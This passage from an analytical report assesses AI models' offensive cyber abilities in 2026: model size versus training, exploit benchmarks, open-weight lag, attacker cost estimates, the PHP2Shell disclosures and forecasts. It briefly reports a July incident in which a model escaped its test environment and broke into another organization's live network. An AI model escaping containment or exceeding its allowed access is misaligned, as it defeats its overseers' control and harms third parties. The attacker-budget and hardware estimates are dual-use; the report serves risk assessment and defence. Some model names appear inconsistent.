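Each model is about twice the size of the one above it, but almost all the improvement comes in the second step, from Opus to Mythos Preview. Musk has guessed that Sonnet has about 1 trillion parameters and Opus 5 trillion. With those figures and Nesov's 10 trillion for Mythos Preview, the first step is a fivefold increase in size that hardly improved cyber ability, and the second is only a doubling. All these estimates have large errors, but none of them suggests that cyber ability rises steadily with size.

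Google's models are another reason to doubt that larger models caused the jump. Nesov estimates that Gemini 3 Pro, from 2025, had several trillion parameters. In Epoch AI's review, it completed none of the attacks in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-step intrusions, while Mythos Preview completed 29 per cent. Opus 4.8, which has the same price as Opus 5, completed 17 per cent.

### Agent software and token budgets

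Better agent software can't explain the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, because Anthropic used the same simple set-up as in its earlier searches for vulnerabilities. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports two further comparisons under equal conditions. One used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known vulnerabilities. Both models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code software, with identical prompts and two hours per task. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15.

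ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. When every model used the same agent software and had up to 300 turns, Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 21 of the 41, and no other model did so on any. One other model succeeded on two when it used its developer's own agent software. Agent software therefore affects the results, but far less than the choice of model does.

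Larger token budgets raise success rates, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit in outside tests. But the advantage remained in these comparisons even though the limits on turns and time were equal. The security company XBOW also found that Mythos Preview was more precise "token-for-token" and missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder.

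Models given the same number of turns can still differ greatly in cost. gentic.news reports that Mythos Preview scored 9.9 out of 16 on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 5.5, but that a run with Mythos Preview cost $36,428, about 12 times as much as one with GPT-5.5. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore give GPT-5.5 many more attempts. The published scores do not show which model would then do better.

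### What training contributed

Anthropic says it "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work independently. Anthropic could still have used heavy reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks, including finding and fixing bugs, which would teach many of the same skills.

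Anthropic interviewed the people involved to check whether AI had done much of the work, and attributed the model's broader gains to human research. It gave outside reviewers more detail about the advances but did not make them public. They could be a better form of reinforcement learning or a method that makes very large models easier to train, so Anthropic's statement fits either explanation.

Comparing two versions of Mythos Preview provides more direct evidence. Some testers had an early version from partway through training. Epoch AI found that its cyber ability was very close to GPT-5.5's. The version that partners received in April was much stronger, and it completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, which the early version had failed. If the early version matched GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, further training of the same model accounts for about four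 of the seven months by which Mythos Preview beat the trend.

The model's size may still have made that training more effective, because a larger model may succeed more often on hard tasks at the start of reinforcement learning and so receive more useful feedback. The comparison shows that size alone wasn't enough, but it doesn't show how much a smaller model would have gained from the same training.

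The best evidence that size caused the jump comes from the smaller models that Anthropic released afterwards. On the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, but Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 above it. Anthropic had apparently not been able to transfer most of the gain to its cheaper model, although it may not have had time.

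Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it matched or beat Mythos 5 on many general tests and came closer to it in finding vulnerabilities, but was far behind in exploiting them. If general improvements in coding and reasoning were enough to produce exploits, Opus 5 should have exploited vulnerabilities nearly as well as Mythos 5.

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks, which could account for the gap. But Anthropic also said it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for such tasks, and Mythos 5 is only modestly better at exploits than Mythos Preview. If both statements about training are accurate, the difference in size becomes a more likely cause. However, "avoided" may cover more than "did not explicitly train". Anthropic may have excluded from Opus 5's training security-related programming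 tasks that were part of the general mix for Mythos Preview.

### GPT-5.5 and the open models

In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reports that the institute sees cyber ability as a by-product of general progress. Later tests showed a gap between the two models. It hadn't appeared earlier partly because both were close to the maximum score on older benchmarks, and partly because some early comparisons used the weaker version of Mythos Preview.

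GPT-5.5 may be as large as Fable 5, so comparing them can't settle whether size caused the jump. Li's method puts GPT-5.5 at an estimated 4.7 trillion parameters, more than Fable 5. If both models are very large, two companies made a similar jump soon after they gained access to systems with more memory, as the hardware argument predicts. But GPT-5.5 is worse at exploits despite apparently being larger, so something other than size must explain that difference.

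Open models show that later training can make up for some of the difference in size. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's 70 narrow tasks four months after Opus 4.6 came out. Li estimates that GLM-5.2 has about 1 trillion parameters, which is between a fifth and two-thirds of the size of Opus 4.6, depending on whether Musk's or Li's figure for Opus is right.

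Its successor, GLM 5.3, could write exploits too. In an October 2026 study described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. This was easier than starting from nothing, because Mozilla had published the fixes, which reveal where the flaws are. If GLM 5.3 is about as large as GLM-5.2, it has perhaps a tenth of the parameters Nesov estimates for Mythos Preview, yet it could write browser exploits six months later.

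### The experiment that would settle it

To separate these causes, a developer could train several models of different sizes on the same data, with the same reinforcement learning. It could then test them with the same agent software, first giving each model the same number of tokens and then the same amount of money. If only the largest model wrote reliable exploits in both tests, size would be a strong explanation. If the smaller models caught up once they could make more attempts for the same money, better training or cheaper tokens would matter more.

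A second experiment could keep model size constant and remove the security and programming tasks from reinforcement learning. Comparing the two versions of Mythos Preview comes closest to this, but Anthropic has not said what training took place between them. No developer has published results from either experiment for models this strong. Comparing Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 is a poor substitute for the first experiment, because nobody outside Anthropic knows their sizes or how similar their training was.

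Mythos Preview therefore gives the hardware argument only modest support. Its size probably helped, since Opus 5 matched its successor in many other ways but fell well short on exploits. However, further training seems to have produced around half of its lead over the trend, and several other models that were probably large showed no comparable jump. The role of new memory systems is even less certain, because it depends on whether the model has closer to 10 trillion parameters than 3.5 trillion. Forecasters have reason to expect larger racks to make such models cheaper and more common, but not to assume that the next increase in memory will bring another jump of this size.

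## When AI cyber attack ability matters broadly

People who disagree about whether AI has already changed cyber security often use different tests. A model can beat experts at a single task long before it can break into a whole company, and both can happen before anyone can measure an increase in harm. The table lists four thresholds and the status of each in December 2026.

| Threshold | What would count | Position |
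|---|---|---|
| Expert-level work on single tasks | A model completes tasks that usually require ten years of experience | Passed in 2025 |
| Complete intrusions | A model breaks into a network and reaches its goal without human help | Passed in tests in April 2026 and on a real network in July; partly passed where defences are strong |
| Real help to novices | People without security skills carry out attacks they could not manage before | Partly passed by April 2026 |
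| Harm across society | AI raises losses or outages clearly above their earlier trend | Forecast; some disruption since October 2026 |

### Expert tasks and complete intrusions

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the first expert-level results on cyber tasks to 2025. In 2023, the best models could do only the work of an apprentice with less than a year's experience. Mythos Preview was the first to reach expert level reliably, in April 2026. The evidence covers few tasks, since only eight of the 70 that AISI uses to compare models over time are at expert level.

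Mythos Preview also completed a whole simulated intrusion that month, but AISI's ranges at the time started with the attacker already inside the network. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from the US defence contractor Booz Allen, describes three real cases that cover some of what those tests left out. In late 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign in which AI did almost all of the work. In July 2026, a model found unknown vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organization's live network (the Hugging Face incident). By mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country.

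The July case is the clearest evidence that a model can complete an intrusion alone. Booz Allen, which sells cyber services to governments, has a commercial interest in calling this a "critical threshold", but the incident happened whether or not that description is right.

Models attack less reliably when targets have ordinary protections. AISI's newest ranges have real-time antivirus software, signed network traffic and patched machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 completed one of these ranges, Doing Life, in only 2 of 10 attempts.

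### RAND's two studies of novices

In RAND's first study, novices and more technical users had eight hours to try capture-the-flag challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. The chatbots may still have helped, but too little for the study to detect.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, running as agents in the Claude Code software. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when an agent got stuck.

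The later study used newer models, which carried out the work themselves instead of advising a person. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, but an attacker would benefit from both.

A bigger weakness is that no novices took part in the second study. RAND infers that anyone able to install Claude Code could get the same results, which is plausible but untested. The low cost may also be slightly misleading, because one model found and used progress another model had already made on the same target. RAND treats this as a separate danger, since an organization that only partly cleans up after one attack could make the next one cheaper.

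RAND considers it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Outside a test, they would also have to choose a target, avoid being traced and profit from the access. A stronger study would give agents to randomly chosen novices and have them attack a network that a security team is actively defending.

### More recorded flaws, and more exploited ones

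Security organizations give each publicly recorded vulnerability a number, called a CVE. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. Anthropic's own programme accounts for 442 of the CVEs, about half a per cent.

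VulnCheck also reports that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, the same share as before. Since the number of recorded flaws roughly doubled, a 1.4 per cent share in both years would mean that the number of exploited flaws rose from about 670 to 1,400.

That calculation may exaggerate the increase. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited vulnerabilities, warns against dividing one count by the other. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, so some of the growth in recorded flaws comes from a change in record-keeping. Attackers also keep using flaws from earlier years. In the first eight months of 2026, Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 new records, while catalogues added 674 flaws that attackers had exploited. At that pace, the catalogues would add about 1,000 over the full year.

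The catalogues can also miss attacks. In November, VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free software that about 100,000 medical providers use to keep patient records. The company set up vulnerable decoy servers in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. None of the flaws appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The experiment shows how quickly attackers react to a new disclosure, but decoys can't show how many clinics lost data or whether the attackers used AI.

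There is little sign that AI-found flaws are more dangerous than others. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that attackers had used about one in a hundred of the flaws AI had found, close to the share for all flaws. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than attack.

Software maintainers have not fixed flaws as fast as AI has found them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws. The list marked 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, so about 4 per cent were marked as fixed. Some of the reports were probably recent, and the list may not have included the latest fixes. Even so, most of the benefit of finding these flaws had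 yet to reach users.

Organizations can't install every fix at once, so they have to choose which to install first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises them to consider whether attackers are using a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed and how much damage an attack would do, instead of relying on severity scores.

### PHP2Shell

The closest thing to a society-wide emergency came in October 2026 and involved PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. Researchers found two critical flaws in PHP during audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in, and then steal data or change the site.

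PHP's developers planned to release fixes on 21 October, but word of the flaws leaked first. Some operators took their sites offline until they could update. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) names the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among the organizations that limited access to their sites. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world.

At least one attacker tried to exploit the flaws before the fix. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's security team, which found an attempt dating from 17 October in its network of decoy servers. By 26 October, attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoys, but nobody had reported the feared mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

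Irei asks whether the response was an overreaction. The low number of attacks doesn't show whether it was, because fast patching may have prevented more. To find out, investigators would need to know how often attackers reached servers that had not yet been patched.

PHP2Shell was one of several serious disclosures in what people came to call "Black October". Afterwards, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) reconsidered the risks of downloadable models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert wrote that emergency responders were under strain, but took this as a sign that the system was working. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and notes that crypto companies are a poor indicator of wider harm because hackers have robbed them for years.

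The disruption in October was measurable, with websites offline and security teams working through emergency updates. To show that AI has caused harm across society, researchers would have to find a lasting rise in losses or outages and rule out other causes. The 2026 counts of flaws and attacks aren't enough to show that.

### Three forecasts and how they turned out

Each forecast in the table has its own definition of success, and only one concerns cyber attacks alone. Sentinel is a team of forecasters that monitors global risks.

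| Forecast | What counts | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, April 2026 | A downloadable model with "Mythos-level capabilities" | 15 December 2026 on average (90 per cent range: May 2026 to May 2028) | Correct for simulated intrusions; unclear for exploits |
| Sentinel, later in 2026 | A Chinese model that scores at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 73 per cent chance by March 2027 | Undecided |
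| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI completes half of the hacking tasks that take five top professionals five hours | December 2026 | Roughly correct |

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that, on three new ranges, a downloadable model had reached this level for the first time. On Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2, a difference that could easily be chance. Moonshot AI had published the weights in November, so Sentinel's average date was about a month late. Being that close was partly luck, since Sentinel's forecast range covered two years.

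The answer is less clear for writing exploits, where Mythos Preview made its largest advance. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested the earlier Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading US models. Moonshot AI says it then deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing it. Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore match Mythos 5 on the ranges but still be well behind it on exploits.

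Sentinel's second forecast is about general ability and also counts closed Chinese models. The two forecasts are consistent, because a 50 per cent chance by mid-December can easily rise to 73 per cent by March. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had both reached 166 on the index by October. A Chinese model could therefore be somewhat weaker and still count. A Sentinel forecaster thought a chip shortage was the main thing that could stop Chinese developers from building such a model.

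*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the cyber part of *AI 2027*, starts from Cybench, a set of 40 competition problems. The fastest human team took 25 hours to solve the hardest one. Dean expected AI to solve all 40 by December 2026. Competition problems always have a solution, but real attackers might try about five approaches before one works, so Dean divided the 25 hours by five. This gave a horizon of five hours for a five-person team, or 25 hours of expert work.

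AISI's results allow a rough check of Dean's forecast. The institute estimates that one expert would need about 20 hours to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. This result is close to Dean's figure and came well before December. But The Last Ones is a single range without defenders, while Dean's definition covers all kinds of hacking tasks.

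After 2026, the *AI 2027* forecast depends much less on evidence from security tests. It predicts that the horizon will rise to 24 hours in April 2027, 400 hours in August and 200,000 hours in December, because it assumes that AI will by then make AI research a thousand times as fast. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon would grow about sixfold in a year, to roughly 29 hours. The forecast's success so far therefore only weakly supports its predictions for late 2027.

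### How long before anyone can download the same ability

Downloadable models matter because their developers can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them, and users can remove their safeguards. Those safeguards can also be weak to begin with, as in AISI's testing, where Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. The open-weight lag is therefore a rough estimate of how long a new ability stays under a developer's control.

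The first two rows of the table come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. The third comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an index from Epoch AI. The fourth is calculated from the release dates of Mythos 5 and of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The last comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

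| Test | Downloadable model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's older ranges | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI's new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed. AISI thinks the gap has stayed roughly the same since July. Open models also seem further behind in cyber attack than in general ability, although the tests and models differ too much for a firm comparison.

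In July, AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now done so on the new ranges, but neither it nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, completed it every time. If open models continue to lag by four to seven months, a downloadable model should complete it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. It could happen slightly earlier, because the older GPT-6 Astra also completed the range.

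A determined attacker would then have a tool that can break into a carefully built network. This would make harm across society more likely, but attackers would still need a reason to act, and networks with active security teams would be harder to break into than Zero Energy.

### Who has enough memory to run the models

Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. That would fill 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, so almost nobody can run it at home.

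Eight Rubin GPUs have enough HBM for the weights and leave about 0.9 terabytes for KV caches. Running them would cost about $29 per hour, or nearly $700 per day, at the operating cost Ibarra and colleagues estimate. Rental companies charge more than their costs, but a small criminal group could still afford to rent the GPUs.

Most attackers wouldn't need to rent whole chips, because they could buy tokens from a company that already hosts the model. AISI estimates that a range attempt of 100 million tokens costs $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table shows roughly how many attempts each category of attacker could afford at these prices if it spent its whole budget on tokens. The categories come from RAND, and Dean reproduces them in the *AI 2027* forecast.

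| Attacker | Budget for one operation | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | $1,000 | 12 | 22 | 840 |
| Professional hacker | $10,000 | 120 | 220 | 8,400 |
| Major criminal group | $1 million | 12,000 | 22,000 | 840,000 |
| State agency | $10 million | 120,000 | 220,000 | 8.4 million |

These attempts were not successful intrusions. GLM-5.2 stalled after about a third of the steps in The Last Ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. A cheap attempt is of little use if the model always fails at the same step. But if stronger open models have similar prices, even an amateur could soon afford several serious attempts on a network.

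Large campaigns need more hardware, but not a huge amount. If a criminal group made 22,000 attempts in a month, it would have to process about 850,000 tokens per second. That would take around 300 H100s at the output rate LMSYS measured for DeepSeek R1, if the model generated every token. The real number should be lower, because most of the tokens an agent processes are earlier text it rereads, which needs memory for KV caches but much less computing. The world's AI chips have as much memory bandwidth as about 21 million H100s, so even a global HBM shortage wouldn't prevent such a campaign.

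Higher memory prices wouldn't do much to stop it either. TrendForce's forecast implies that the HBM in a GPU like Rubin will cost about $4,700 more in 2027. Over four years of continuous use, that comes to about 13 cents per hour, or 4 per cent of Rubin's estimated operating cost, before any markup by NVIDIA. Export controls on HBM don't raise these costs outside China.

The need for HBM pushes small attackers towards rented chips and hosted models, where a provider could notice suspicious activity and close the account. This protection depends on providers looking for attacks, and it weakens as models shrink. GLM-5.2 has an estimated 1 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it would fit on two Rubin GPUs. If a later model with a tenth as many parameters reached the same ability, its weights would take 50 gigabytes, and an attacker could run it on two gaming cards without anyone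 else knowing.

### Whether Mythos is just another bug-finding tool

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nesov questioned whether it would affect security much more than a new fuzzer or static analyser. A fuzzer feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and a static analyser searches code for errors without running it. Any new method of this kind, even a simple one, finds many unknown flaws at first because the flaws that older tools could find have mostly been fixed. A large number of discoveries is therefore better evidence of how much unexamined code there is than of how powerful the tool is.

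Some of the 2026 evidence fits this view. Recorded flaws doubled, yet attackers exploited only a small share of them. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, argues that the number of flaws fixed in an update is misleading because some are much easier to exploit than others. Developers have also begun to adapt, as they did to earlier tools. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle in September because AI was finding so many flaws, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

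Nesov thought one real difference between Mythos Preview and a fuzzer was that Mythos Preview could also exploit or fix some of the flaws it found. A fuzzer typically leaves a person with a list of crashes to sort through. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real and serious, so being able to write one saves time for both defenders and attackers.

AI cyber attack ability also makes slow repairs more dangerous, because a model can turn a published fix into an attack before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 doing this with Firefox. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that figure from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. An organization that installs updates every two weeks would be too late for most of those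 attacks, unless it handles urgent fixes separately.

One reply to Nesov accepted that Mythos Preview alone might be no more disruptive than a new fuzzer, but pointed out that a stronger model would follow within three to six months, and then another. Software teams can recover from one burst of discoveries, but may not if the next begins before they have dealt with the last. The release dates support this reply: Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) wrote "It is a new world out there" in response to the autumn's figures.

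The long-term result depends on whether developers fix flaws faster than they create new ones. If they do, each new model will eventually find fewer flaws in well-maintained software. Dean tentatively expected conditions to start favouring defenders by 2028. Old equipment and abandoned programs would benefit least, because nobody may be left to repair them. Nesov's comparison fairly describes the surge in discoveries, but it understates the effect of automated exploits and of new models arriving every few months.

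### What early access is worth to defenders

Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting access no longer made sense because downloadable models were catching up. The cyber security agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

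AISI's later results suggest that Uren's forecast was too early. In June, the best open model performed like closed models from November 2025 to February 2026. No open model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges until November. Early access therefore gave defenders around seven months, if they trusted Anthropic to keep its own model from being stolen or misused.

The lead in ability was modest. At AISI's doubling time, a lag of four to seven months means the closed model can handle tasks about two to three times as long. Dean polled ten security specialists about a cyber conflict between the US and China. On average, they thought the US would need AI that could handle tasks about 23 times as long as China's could to gain at least an extra month's lead by sabotaging China's AI projects. Defending ordinary companies is a different problem, but their answers suggest that a small lead rarely decides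 the outcome by itself.

Time helps defenders only if they can fix the flaws they find. If maintainers took seven months to fix the 217 flaws on Anthropic's list, the other 4,866 would take them about 13 years at the same pace. They will probably speed up as AI writes and tests more of the fixes, but users also have to install the fixes. With PHP2Shell, defenders found the flaws and prepared a fix, but someone tried to exploit the flaws four days before the fix came out.
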